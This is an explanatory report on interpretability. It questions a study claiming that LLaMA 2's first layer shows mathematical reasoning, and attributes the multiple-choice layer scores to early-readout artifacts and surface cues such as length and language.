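# Mathematical Reasoning in the Lowest Layers of Language Models: The Evidence and the Limits

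## How layers work and what counts as mathematical reasoning

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It passes the text through a stack of similar processing stages, called layers. In *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) reported that even the first layer of LLaMA 2, a family of models from Meta, shows some mathematical reasoning, and that the top layer does little better on the same test. The question is whether the test measured reasoning or something else. Chen and colleagues guessed that the gap between the first and top layers was small in the smallest model either because the training text contained too little mathematics or because the model was too weak at mathematics even at its top layer.

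### From text to prediction

A tokenizer first splits the input into tokens, short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, has 50,257 tokens. Each token has an embedding, a vector of numbers that the model learned in training. The vector has 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2, 4,096 in the smallest LLaMA 2 and 8,192 in the largest. The layers change these vectors little by little. An output step then converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software uses these probabilities to pick one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A bare sum and a story about cookies both enter the model as tokens. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), a review from mathematics education, remarks that every task is therefore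 a word problem for a language model.

One layer consists of an attention step and a feed-forward step. Attention moves information between tokens. The feed-forward step, a small network also known as an MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector and leave the old contents in place. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give the update in four lines. With the layers numbered from 1, layer $l$ computes

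$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1}))$$
$$\hat{h}_l = h_{l-1} + a_l$$
$$m_l = \mathrm{FeedForward}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$$
$$h_l = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

where $h_0$ holds the embeddings and Norm rescales each vector to a standard size. A token's hidden state after layer $l$ is its vector in $h_l$. Adding up all the updates in a model of $L$ layers gives

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (a_l + m_l).$$

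This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps whatever a layer adds until a later layer removes it. A researcher who finds a number's value in a hidden state halfway through the model therefore can't assume that a middle layer computed it, because the embedding may have put it there before the first layer ran.

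A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it yields one next-token prediction. LLaMA 2 has 32, 40 or 80 layers, depending on model size. The lowest layers are the first few above the embeddings, but many studies use "early layers" for anything up to the middle of the stack, which in the largest LLaMA 2 means the first 40 layers. A finding about the lower half of a model may therefore not hold at layer 1.

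### A sum on its way up the stack

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) study "mental math", problems such as "42 + 20 - 15 =" that a model answers at once, without written working. In the Llama 3 models they mainly use, each of these numbers is a single token, so the prompt has six tokens, not counting spaces and a start marker: 42, +, 20, -, 15 and =. The answer, 47, is also a single token, so the model produces it in one forward pass. Llama-3-8B gets about 93% of random problems of this form right.

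The model makes its prediction from the vector at the last position, which holds the equals sign. Before the first layer, that vector is only the embedding of "=", so if the output step used it directly, the prediction could depend only on the equals sign. Elhage and colleagues show that such a zero-layer model can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

In the first attention step, a token can take in information from itself and every token before it. The equals sign comes last, so its vector can receive information from all five earlier tokens. But the information from each token depends only on that token's embedding and, at most, its place in the sequence. When the first layer's attention copies from the position of 15, the vector there does not yet contain information about the minus sign to its left, nor does the vector at 20 contain information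 about 42.

After one layer, the last position can hold the parts of the sum and whatever a single feed-forward step can compute from a blend of them. It cannot hold a result computed at another position. Suppose the model forms the subtotal 62 at the position of 20. The first layer's attention would have to fetch 42 and its feed-forward step would have to do the addition, so the equals sign could pick up the 62 in the second layer at the earliest. The position of 42 can contribute only the number and its place, at any depth, because attention cannot reach later positions.

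One layer could still produce the answer, since a single feed-forward step could in principle map the right blend of inputs to 47. Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer model with attention but no feed-forward step can only combine the word-pair statistics of the zero-layer model with what they call skip-trigrams, in which an earlier token A and the present token B together shift the probability that C comes next. A skip-trigram could, for example, make certain numbers more likely after "42 … =". A real first layer also has a feed-forward step and can do more, but how much more has to be determined by experiment. In a model that splits numbers into digits, the first layer would also have to combine 4 and 2 before any position represented forty-two.

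### Reading a prediction before the last layer

The model's actual prediction is $\mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_L)\,W)$, where $W$ is the matrix of the output step. An early readout applies the same step to the hidden state of a lower layer:

$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\,W).$$

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method as the "logit lens" in *interpreting GPT* (2020). Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the final state $h_L$ equals $h_l$ plus the updates from all later layers, and that the early readout sets those updates to zero.

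Ordinary training doesn't prepare the output step to read lower layers. It compares only the final prediction with the token that came next, so $W$ adapts to the hidden states of the last layer. Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) point this out in *LayerSkip*. They wanted usable predictions from lower layers to save computation, so they added a term to the training objective that also scores those layers' readouts.

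Without such training, an early readout can go wrong in at least two ways, both described by Belrose and colleagues. First, the later layers' updates may have an average far from zero, which the output step depends on. Setting those updates to zero then gives the output step a kind of vector it never received in training. Second, the same feature may have a different form at different depths, and their tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer. To show how bad this could get, nostalgebraist imagines a model that does the same computation as GPT-2, except that every layer first rotates the vectors in some arbitrary way. All the information would survive, but the early readouts would be nonsense.

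A poor early readout does not prove that a hidden state lacks the answer. A reasonably good one also needs careful interpretation, because the output step assigns a probability to every token whatever vector it receives. If a few candidate answers are compared, one will rank highest even if the hidden state holds nothing about the problem.

### Four senses of mathematical reasoning

Much of the disagreement about early layers comes from the word "reasoning", which covers at least four abilities in this literature. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, the usual source of test problems. It contains 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies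 and shares them equally among 16 people. The solution has three steps: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies each.

The least demanding ability is representing numbers. A model has it if we can recover from a hidden state that "16" stands for sixteen, or that it is larger than 12. When every number has its own token, a lookup table is enough for this. The embedding is such a table, so what we recover after layer 1 may come entirely from the embedding.

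Calculating, such as getting 96 from 8 × 12, requires the model to combine at least two tokens and produce something that none of them contains. Chen and colleagues found almost no pure calculation in the lower layers of LLaMA 2, so their claim about the first layer cannot mean that it calculates.

A third ability is recognising a sound solution. The model receives a problem along with several finished solutions and has to favour the correct one, so it need not produce any of the steps itself. Cobbe and colleagues regard judging solutions as easier than producing them. They trained separate models, called verifiers, to rank 100 attempted solutions to each problem, and this improved results about as much as making the model thirty times larger would have. But they also noticed that a small verifier did well when ranking the output of a much larger model, and they suspected that verifiers often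 rely on fairly coarse heuristics instead of checking the work thoroughly. In the worst case, a model can pass a test of recognition without any reasoning by using a surface cue, such as the length of the text or the frequency of its words, that happens to predict the right option.

Most people would take "reasoning" to mean producing a multi-step solution. The model must determine what to compute and in what order, then carry it out. This ability can be separated from calculation. The models in Cobbe and colleagues' experiments often made arithmetic mistakes, and the team had a calculator supply the result whenever a model wrote a calculation in a special notation. The model still had to determine which calculations to write, such as multiplying the number of dozens by twelve.

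### One pass or many

Models usually produce such solutions in a chain of thought, writing out intermediate steps before the answer, with a further forward pass for each token. Within one pass, information only moves upwards, so, as Csordás and colleagues note, the number of layers limits how many computations can build on one another. This limit applies to mental math, but writing out the steps removes it. Once a model has written "42 + 20 = 62", the 62 is an input token like any other, and even the first layer can use it on the next pass. Cobbe and colleagues found that a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the GSM8K test problems when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when they trained it to give only the final answer.

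Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the gains in capability since GPT-4 to written-out reasoning, and a smaller part to more reasoning within a single pass. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on work at Google DeepMind to measure the longest run of computation that does not pass through anything readable. If written tokens count as readable and hidden states do not, that run in an ordinary model is about as long as one pass through the layers.

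Models of late 2026 prove open problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof was found with Anthropic's model Claude. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) ran computer checks on the proof, and it passed all of them. Whole systems produce such results over many passes. The question here is what happens inside a single pass, and at what depth.

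### What the different kinds of evidence can measure

Answer scoring, the method behind the LLaMA 2 claim, compares the probabilities that a model gives to ready-made answers. The scores alone do not show whether a preference for one answer comes from reasoning or from a surface cue. An early readout measures how closely a hidden state already resembles a finished prediction. The resemblance is often slight in the lowest layers, and *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that early layers mostly favour tokens that are common in any text.

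A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some quantity, such as the subtotal 62 in the example above, from hidden states. If it succeeds, the hidden states contain that information, but the model may not use it. Belrose and colleagues warn that probes can rely on features unrelated to the model's own performance.

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to interfere with it. In an ablation, they remove or replace part of the computation, perhaps a whole layer, and see what fails. This can show that the model needs the part, but it may not show why. For example, a model without its first layer may fail at sums because it can no longer process any text. Activation patching is more selective, since it copies a hidden state from one run into another. A researcher might run the model on "42 + 30 - 15 =", take the hidden state at the position of 30 after layer 10,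 and use it to replace the state at the position of 20 in the original run on "42 + 20 - 15 =". If the answer changes from 47 to 57, the computation at the equals sign still used information from that position after layer 10, so the first ten layers had not finished the sum.

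## Scoring multiple-choice answers from each layer of LLaMA 2

In December 2023, Chen and colleagues published a study of LLaMA 2 in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They compared layers using multiple-choice questions because the lower layers tend to repeat words instead of forming sentences, which would have made it unfair to compare generated text. They caution that the results need not match what LLaMA 2 can generate. The two can differ a good deal. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), a study that removed layers from models, found that likelihood scores depend mostly on shallow layers, while reasoning and generation need the middle and deep ones.

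### Making the wrong answers

The two word-problem tests draw on GSM8K. To get convincing wrong answers, Chen and colleagues trained the 13B model further on GSM8K and then sampled solutions from it 100 times. They extracted and checked every formula in these solutions. Solutions that were wrong only because of calculation errors became the wrong options in a test called MPS-Cal. Some solutions had a wrong final answer even though every calculation was right, so the error had to be in the reasoning. These became the wrong options in MPS-Rea. MPS-Cal has 712 questions with an average of three options, and MPS-Rea has 1,000 questions with an average of 4.9.

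In one MPS-Rea question, 12 monkeys collect 10 piles of bananas and share them equally. Six piles have 9 hands of 14 bananas each, and the others have 12 hands of 9. In the correct solution, the first six piles contain 756 bananas and the other four contain 432, for a total of 1,188, or 99 per monkey. One wrong option uses six remaining piles instead of four, which gives 648 bananas, then adds 720 instead of 648 and ends with 123 per monkey. Each calculation in that option is correct as written. In an MPS-Cal question about juice boxes, by contrast, all three options multiply 25, 5 and 3, and only one gets 375.

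The other tests cover bare arithmetic, logic, truthfulness and facts. The arithmetic test has 3,600 questions with four options each, and each wrong option is the right result shifted by a random amount of up to 20. Reclor contains 500 logic questions from graduate admissions tests. TruthfulQA tests whether a model favours true answers over false ones, and LAMA tests whether it can identify the missing term in a factual statement, such as the twin city of Bordeaux.

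### How a layer picks an option

For the word problems, the prompt consists of four solved examples and the question. The model scores each option separately, as a continuation of this prompt, and never sees the options side by side. The option with the highest log-probability wins. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out how evaluation software usually computes this number. It appends the option to the question, runs the model once over the whole text and adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens:

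$$\log P(o \mid q) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(o_j \mid q, o_1, \ldots, o_{j-1}).$$

Here $q$ is the question with its prompt, and $o_1$ to $o_m$ are the $m$ tokens of the option. The model gets a point if the correct option's total is higher than every wrong option's.

Chen and colleagues apply this rule to every layer, but they do not explain how they obtain probabilities from layers below the top. They cite *DoLa* (2023) for the rule, which introduced a method for making a model's answers more factual by contrasting its final layer's predictions with those of a lower layer. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this method needs a next-token distribution from each layer's output. So the layer scores most likely come from early readouts, with $p_l$ in place of $p$ in the formula.

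### The layer scores

In the 7B model, the MPS-Rea score stays between 44.6% and 44.9% from layer 1 to layer 14. It rises to 52.1% at layer 26, drops to 42.2% at layer 31 and ends at 47.0% in the last layer, only 2.2 points above the first.

| Model | First layer | Highest score | Last layer but one | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 44.8% | 52.1% (layer 26) | 42.2% | 47.0% |
| 13B | 44.9% | 52.0% (layer 36) | 40.6% | 46.6% |
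| 70B | 44.7% | 51.9% (layer 80) | 36.8% | 51.9% |

All three models score worse just below the top layer than they do at the first layer. In the 70B model, layer 80 alone then adds 15 points. The model is unlikely to lose much of its reasoning by layer 79 and recover it in layer 80, so at least near the top, the scores must partly depend on how well a layer's hidden states suit the output step.

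Chen and colleagues inferred from these scores, and those on logic and truthfulness, that every layer has some capacity for abstract thinking, whereas calculation and factual knowledge sit mainly in the upper layers. In the 7B model, the LAMA score rises from 3.8% at the first layer to 57.9% at the last, and the MPS-Cal score from 8.4% to 28.7%. They also noticed that the first 15 or so layers of all three models score almost the same, although the models differ in width, and suggested that layers specialise only further up.

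The paper conjectures that the gap on MPS-Rea is small in the 7B model because its training text contained too little mathematics or because even its top layer has too little ability. Either would explain why the last layer does not score higher, but not how the first layer reaches 44.8%.

The comparison between model sizes uses the last layers. Larger models did only slightly better at facts and arithmetic. From the 7B to the 70B model, LAMA scores rose from 57.9% to 58.7%, and whole-number arithmetic scores rose from 67.9% to 70.8%. On MPS-Cal, the 70B model scored 48% and the two smaller models about 30%. Most of its advantage on word problems came from those that take three to six steps. All three models did well on problems with one or two steps and badly on those with seven. Chen and colleagues inferred that greater size mainly improves reasoning, and only beyond some threshold between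 13 and 70 billion parameters.

### What guessing would score

Chen and colleagues do not compare their layer scores with guessing, so the next table adds guessing rates, each calculated as one divided by the average number of options they report.

| Test | Options | Guessing | First layer (7B, 13B, 70B) | Last layer (7B, 13B, 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPS-Rea | 4.9 | 20% | 44.8%, 44.9%, 44.7% | 47.0%, 46.6%, 51.9% |
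| MPS-Cal | 3 | 33% | 8.4%, 8.6%, 8.0% | 28.7%, 30.8%, 48.2% |
| Reclor | 4 | 25% | 14.4%, 14.8%, 15.0% | 20.0%, 24.2%, 26.4% |
| LAMA | 9.7 | 10% | 3.8%, 5.0%, 5.0% | 57.9%, 58.0%, 58.7% |

The LAMA scores for the two larger models may be unreliable. The two models' published scores are identical to two decimal places for the first 29 layers, probably because someone copied one row into the other. The 7B scores do not have this problem. Chance performance on TruthfulQA is harder to determine, because several answers to a question can be true. If one true answer is compared with about four false ones, guessing gives roughly 20%, and the first layers score between 20% and 22%.

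Guessing does better than these rates if the number of options varies from question to question. For example, if half the MPS-Rea questions had 3 options and the other half had 6.8, the average would still be 4.9, but guessing would be right 24% of the time. The number probably does vary, since an easy problem yields few wrong solutions in 100 attempts and a hard one yields many. But for guessing to reach 45%, about nine in ten questions would need to have just two options and the rest about 28 each. So the first layer very likely beats guessing on MPS-Rea. On the other tests, variation would put the first layer even further below guessing.

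On MPS-Cal, the first layer of the 7B model already scores far below chance. It picks the correct solution for 60 of the 712 questions, while random guessing would get about 237. The difference is too large to be bad luck, and a layer whose preferences had nothing to do with correctness would score about as well as guessing. Unless the scoring code has a fault, something in the text of the wrong solutions regularly earns them a higher probability than the correct one. The most likely cause is a surface cue that happens to correlate with being wrong, since a layer with even a little skill at arithmetic would favor the correct solution.

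Surface cues probably affect the upper layers too. Read at their last layers, the 7B and 13B models score below chance on both MPS-Cal and Reclor. In the arithmetic test, the 7B model picks the right quotient of two decimal numbers with five or six digits 13% of the time, while guessing would give 25%.

If the first layer's choices follow surface cues on the other three tests, they probably do so on MPS-Rea too. The cue may work in the opposite direction there because Chen and colleagues used different criteria to select the wrong solutions for MPS-Cal and MPS-Rea. Solutions with faulty reasoning could differ from correct ones in length or wording in a way that solutions with calculation errors do not.

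The nearly constant scores in the lowest layers fit this explanation. Each of the first 14 layers of the 7B model gets between 446 and 449 of the 1,000 answers correct. The totals should vary by more than three questions if each layer attempted the problems independently, but they would barely vary if every layer picked the same option for the same superficial reason. The three models' scores also start within two questions of one another. Meta trained the models separately and gave them hidden states of different widths, but they share the same answer options, prompt and scoring rule.

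A flat score may conceal gradual progress. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that accuracy counts each question as right or wrong, so a steady rise in the correct answer's probability has no effect until that answer becomes the most probable. They were discussing changes during training, but the same is true of changes from layer to layer. The probabilities would reveal gradual progress, but Chen and colleagues report only accuracy. Hidden progress between layers 1 and 14 would still not explain a score of 44.8% at layer 1.

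### Length and wording

Length is an obvious candidate for the cue. Every token in an option adds a negative number to its total, so longer options tend to score lower. Biderman and colleagues warn that the rule may often select the shortest option, and *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, gives the same warning.

The effect could be especially large at the first layer. If an early readout had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over LLaMA 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each token in a solution would contribute $-\log 32{,}000$, or about $-10.4$, to the total. A solution of 50 tokens would get about $-519$ and one of 60 tokens about $-622$, whatever they contained. The shortest solution would always get the highest total, so the layer's score would be the share of questions in which the correct solution is the shortest.

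A real first layer tends to favour common tokens rather than spread its probability evenly, so a solution made of common words would also have an advantage. But only a few tokens matter for the reasoning. In the problem about the monkeys, the first wrong option makes its mistake at the "6" in "the remaining 6 piles", which should be "4". Most other tokens are words such as "bananas" and "had", or sums that follow from the numbers already written. At the last layer, many of these tokens are easy to predict and barely lower the solution's score, so one implausible number can stand out. At the first layer, every token lowers the score a lot, and a few extra words can outweigh the error.

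There are two usual corrections. One divides an option's total by its length, in tokens, characters or bytes. The other compares the total with what the option would get without the question:

$$\log P(o \mid q) - \log P(o \mid \text{"Answer:"}).$$

The second correction also adjusts for wording that is likely after any question. Both corrections existed before 2023. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) described dividing by length as standard and proposed a version of the second correction, because different phrasings of a correct answer compete for probability when only one of them is among the options. *OLMES* notes that Meta's evaluations of its Llama models divided by the number of characters. Chen and colleagues mention no correction, and their printed formula has none. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a more recent collection of mathematics questions, uses length-corrected scores so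 that short answers such as "(0,0)" are not favored for being short.

The choice of score can change a result substantially. Qian and colleagues compared six Norwegian models under two evaluation setups, which differed in their correction for length, among other things, and the second largely reversed the first's ranking. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (2024) makes a similar point in its title. A corrected score is not necessarily a good one, however. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, subtracting the score an answer gets without the question often helped to separate small models from chance, but was much less useful with larger ones. For the layers of LLaMA 2, it would be best to report several versions of the score side by side.

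Some evidence suggests that early layers have no built-in preference for length. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reads a prediction from each layer of a model that handles both images and text. The early layers give about the same probability to a short correct answer as to a long wrong one, and in one example a preference for the long answer first appears at layer 7. However, the model chooses between letters that stand for the options, so the number of tokens in an option does not directly affect the score. When whole solutions are scored, as in MPS-Rea, summing over tokens can by itself produce a bias towards short options, even if nothing in the hidden states represents length.

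The two examples that Chen and colleagues print are too few to show what is typical of 1,000 questions. In both the juice-box question and the monkey question, the correct solution is neither the shortest option nor the longest. A layer that always chose the shortest would get both wrong, which might help explain the low score on MPS-Cal but not the high one on MPS-Rea. The correct solution to the monkey question uses "bunches", while the question and the wrong options use "piles", so a preference for words from the question would count against it. Length and wording remain possible explanations for the 45%, but neither has been shown to produce it.

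### Choosing an answer without the question

A direct way to look for such cues is to hide the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models, including LLaMA 2 70B, only the four answer options for questions from three well-known multiple-choice collections. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and collection, the model clearly beat a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer letter.

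LLaMA 2 did best on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, where it chose the correct answer 58.5% of the time, 33 points above the baseline. HellaSwag was the only one of the three tests in which people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones. Balepur and colleagues suspect that differences in style between the two kinds of text revealed the correct answers.

MPS-Rea may have the same weakness. Its wrong solutions come from a model, while GSM8K includes a human-written solution to every problem. If Chen and colleagues used those as the correct options, which they do not state, every question has one human-written option and several machine-written ones. The difference in style may be smaller than in HellaSwag, since the 13B model was further trained on GSM8K to imitate its solutions.

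The wrong solutions were sampled from a version of LLaMA 2, which might also lower the upper layers' scores. LLaMA 2 almost necessarily assigns such text a fairly high probability. Near the top layers, where the readout is closer to the model's real predictions, this could favour the wrong options and offset some of the benefit of better mathematics. The gap between the first and last layers would then be small for a reason unrelated to training data or ability. Nobody seems to have tested this.

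The results on hidden questions do not apply directly to MPS-Rea. In Balepur and colleagues' main experiment, the models saw all the options at once and could compare them. For instance, if three answers to a mathematics question are odd and one is even, a model might choose the even one. Chen and colleagues had each option scored alone, which rules out such comparisons. Balepur and colleagues also had models judge each option alone as true or false, without the question. On two of the three collections, the models did worse this way than when they saw the options together. On HellaSwag, two smaller models did better when they judged each option alone, so features of a single option can be enough to guide a model's choice.

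A model can also answer correctly without seeing the question by legitimate means, such as inferring the question from the options. Balepur and colleagues had models guess the missing question and then answer it. They examined 43 cases from a science test in which LLaMA 2 answered correctly this way and one of the options could answer its guessed question. In 42% of these cases, the guessed question meant the same as the original. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports similar behaviour in newer models that reason in writing, and warns that success from the options alone does not prove a test is flawed.

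Something similar could happen in MPS-Rea. The wrong solution about the monkeys gives 648 bananas for the remaining piles but then adds 720, and a careful reader can spot the inconsistency without knowing the question. A full model might detect it too. This is much less plausible at layer 1, because the single attention step would have to retrieve the earlier result and the single feed-forward step would have to detect the mismatch.

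### Tests that would tell reasoning from surface cues

Nobody appears to have published a reanalysis of the MPS-Rea scores, although most of the necessary checks need little computation. The first check, which doesn't require a neural network, is to always choose the option with the fewest tokens. If this rule gets about 45% on MPS-Rea, length alone could account for the first layer's result. That explanation would be more convincing if the rule also reproduced the low first-layer scores on MPS-Cal, Reclor and LAMA. A similar check could rank options by how common their words are.

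Researchers could next remove the question and score the options at every layer again. The first layer's accuracy should fall to the guessing rate if it depends on reasoning about the question, and stay the same if it depends on the length or style of the options. If many questions can be answered from the options alone, researchers could drop them and rescore the rest. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, flags a question when at least two of three strong models can answer it without seeing the question text. It uses three models because results from a single model are noisier.

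Another useful comparison would be a model with LLaMA 2's architecture and random weights. It has not been trained on any text, so any score above guessing must come from the options and the scoring rule. A related test would apply the output step directly to the embeddings, because a model with no layers cannot connect a solution to the question. If it also scored about 45%, the first layer would add nothing to the score.

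These checks would miss a cue that depends on the question but requires no reasoning, such as the number of words an option shares with the question. Catching such a cue requires changing the question so that a different option becomes correct. If the monkeys had collected 12 piles instead of 10, six piles would remain, so a solution that finds 432 bananas in them would be wrong and one that finds 648 would be right. A layer that reasons should switch from the first solution to the second. The options are the same in both versions, so their length and style cannot cause the switch. Balepur and colleagues recommend building tests from closely matched pairs like this.

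### When only the correct answer is in another language

Chen and colleagues also ran a multilingual version of the word-problem tests. They translated the correct solution of each problem into Chinese, French, Spanish or Thai and left the question and the wrong solutions in English. They also kept the solved examples in the prompt in English, because some of them had found in earlier work that English examples help with multilingual reasoning.

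Here the scores fall as the layers get deeper, most steeply in the 13B model. They recover slightly near the top, but the last layer still does worse than the lower ones. The decline is much weaker in the upper layers of the 70B model. The lower layers score about as well with French and Spanish solutions as with English ones. The team concluded that the lower layers hold general multilingual abilities, which fade with depth. As further evidence, they plotted hidden states, which lie close together for English, French and Spanish at the first layer but form a separate cluster for every language at the last.

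The test may instead measure how strongly each layer favors English, in which case the results need not reflect any loss of ability. The translated solution is the only option that is not in English, and it follows an English question and four English examples. Text like that nearly always continues in English, so a layer that predicts text well should give a French solution a low probability, even if it fully represents the solution's meaning. The readouts become better predictions in higher layers, so the correct option's language should lower its score more there.

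This could also explain the weaker decline in the 70B model. The switch to French is unexpected, so the first few words after it get low probability. A model that handles French well can then predict the rest of the solution easily and loses little more probability, whereas a model that handles French poorly keeps losing probability at every token.

The lower layers are harder to interpret. If the first layer could detect sound reasoning, it would have to detect it equally well in French. It seems more likely that the layer relies on some other cue that survives translation. Length in tokens could roughly survive translation into French and Spanish. But Thai usually takes many more tokens than English in LLaMA 2's vocabulary, so a layer that favoured short options should do much worse with Thai solutions. Chen and colleagues describe the lower layers as comparable across languages, which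 counts against token length as the only cue.

Translating all the options, not just the correct one, would remove language as a cue. If the upper layers lose the ability to process a solution in French, their scores should still fall with depth. If they only assign higher probability to English text, the decline should disappear, because that bias would affect every option equally.

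## What the next-token prediction looks like at each layer

Chen and colleagues' layer scores most likely rely on early readouts, so the result at layer 1 is only as reliable as an early readout at that depth. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist examined GPT-2's top guess after each layer and found a rough progression from nonsense, to shallow guesses with the right part of speech, to good guesses. For instance, the early guesses after "GPT-3, an" included "enormous" and "massive". But the lowest layers just as often produced words with no apparent connection to the text, such as "Garland".

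### Correcting the readout with a tuned lens

The readout works better on GPT-2 than on some other models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that the top guess in more than half the layers is often the token the model has just read, which is rarely a plausible continuation. They also measured how far the readout favours some tokens regardless of the text, by comparing its average prediction over many texts with the model's average final prediction. In EleutherAI's GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differ by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the final predictions of EleutherAI's Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

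The tuned lens transforms the hidden state before it reaches the output step:

$$p_l^{\text{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\,W).$$

The matrix $A_l$ translates the features of layer $l$ into the form they take at the last layer, and the constant vector $b_l$ stands in for the average contribution of the layers that the readout skips. Together they make up an affine map, which means a linear map plus a constant. The model itself stays fixed while training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise the average divergence between the final prediction $p_L$ and the tuned readout:

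$$D(p_L \,\|\, p_l^{\text{tuned}}) = \sum_v p_L(v) \log \frac{p_L(v)}{p_l^{\text{tuned}}(v)}.$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The lens is trained to match the model's own prediction, not the token that actually came next, so training does not reward it for learning information that the model lacks.

The tuned lens's predictions were closer to the model's final prediction than the plain readout's at nearly every depth, and they were much less biased. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens relies on the same features as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they erased one direction at a time from the hidden states. The directions whose removal most affected the lens's output also tended to be those that most affected the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. In Pythia 160M, they altered the hidden states and compared the resulting changes in the two outputs.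 These changes agreed less in the lower layers, so the evidence for the lens is weakest in the layers this report examines.

### Common words at the first layer

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, LLaMA 2 7B and Llama-3-8B. They gave each model Wikipedia passages cut off at random points and recorded the top prediction for the next token at every layer. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of these predictions were among the ten most common tokens in the language, such as "the", compared with only about a third of the final predictions. The other models, including the LLaMA 2 model that Chen and colleagues tested, followed a similar pattern.

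In Pythia-6.9B, later layers replaced about 80% of the first-layer guesses that were among the ten most common tokens, and almost all of those outside the thousand most common. Words that carry little meaning settle earliest. When the final prediction is a determiner such as "the" or "a", it first becomes the top guess around layer 5 on average, in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B. Nouns, verbs and adjectives take until about layer 20.

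Gupta and colleagues explain the common words as a sensible guess under ignorance. The lowest layers have gathered little context, and a model that knows nothing about a text does best by predicting whatever is frequent in general. But the guess could also come from the lens. Suppose a lens found nothing useful in the hidden state and gave the same distribution $q$ everywhere. Its average training loss would be

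$$\mathbb{E}[D(p_L \,\|\, q)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_v p_L(v)\log p_L(v)\Big] - \sum_v \bar p(v) \log q(v),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the final predictions. Only the last term depends on $q$, and the loss is smallest when $q = \bar p$. So even a lens that ignored its input would learn to predict common tokens.

To check for such a bias, Gupta and colleagues compared the average probability that the lens gives each token with the average at the final layer, and the two matched. A lens that ignored its input would also pass this check, because it would learn $\bar p$. They also retrained the lens after cutting the contribution of "the" to the training loss by a factor of 1,000, and "the" remained the second most frequent top guess in the early layers. This is better evidence that the preference does not come just from seeing "the" so often in training.

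Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) give more reason for doubt in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which compares several lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix hardly changed the hidden state. When they removed the constant $b_l$, the tuned readout became almost identical to the plain one. The tuned lens's better predictions at these depths therefore came from the constant alone, and they conclude that the lens was not using the input.

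Pythia's first-layer readout can't be completely constant, because it would then make the same top guess everywhere, and about a quarter of its top guesses fall outside the ten most common tokens. Some of this variation probably reflects the token just read, just as a model with no layers can learn which tokens tend to follow others. A list of common words isn't evidence of mathematical reasoning, whether the frequencies come from the hidden state or from the lens.

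### Gathering the options, then choosing

Multiple-choice questions have few valid answers, which makes the model's prediction easier to follow from layer to layer. Gupta and colleagues gave models four solved examples and then a question from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, to answer with a letter from A to D. They tracked how highly the tuned lens ranked each letter. In about the first half of the layers, all four letters rose to the top of the ranking. In the second half, the top-ranked letter kept changing, with A ranked first somewhat more often in the middle layers, before the model settled on an answer. The same two phases appeared when the model labeled a text as "positive" or "negative".

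The researchers checked this without a lens by using activation patching. They ran the model on a sentiment question, copied the hidden state at the last position after some layer, and inserted it at the same layer and position in a run on an MMLU question. When they patched an early layer, Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter from A to D. When they patched a layer past the transition between the phases, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead.

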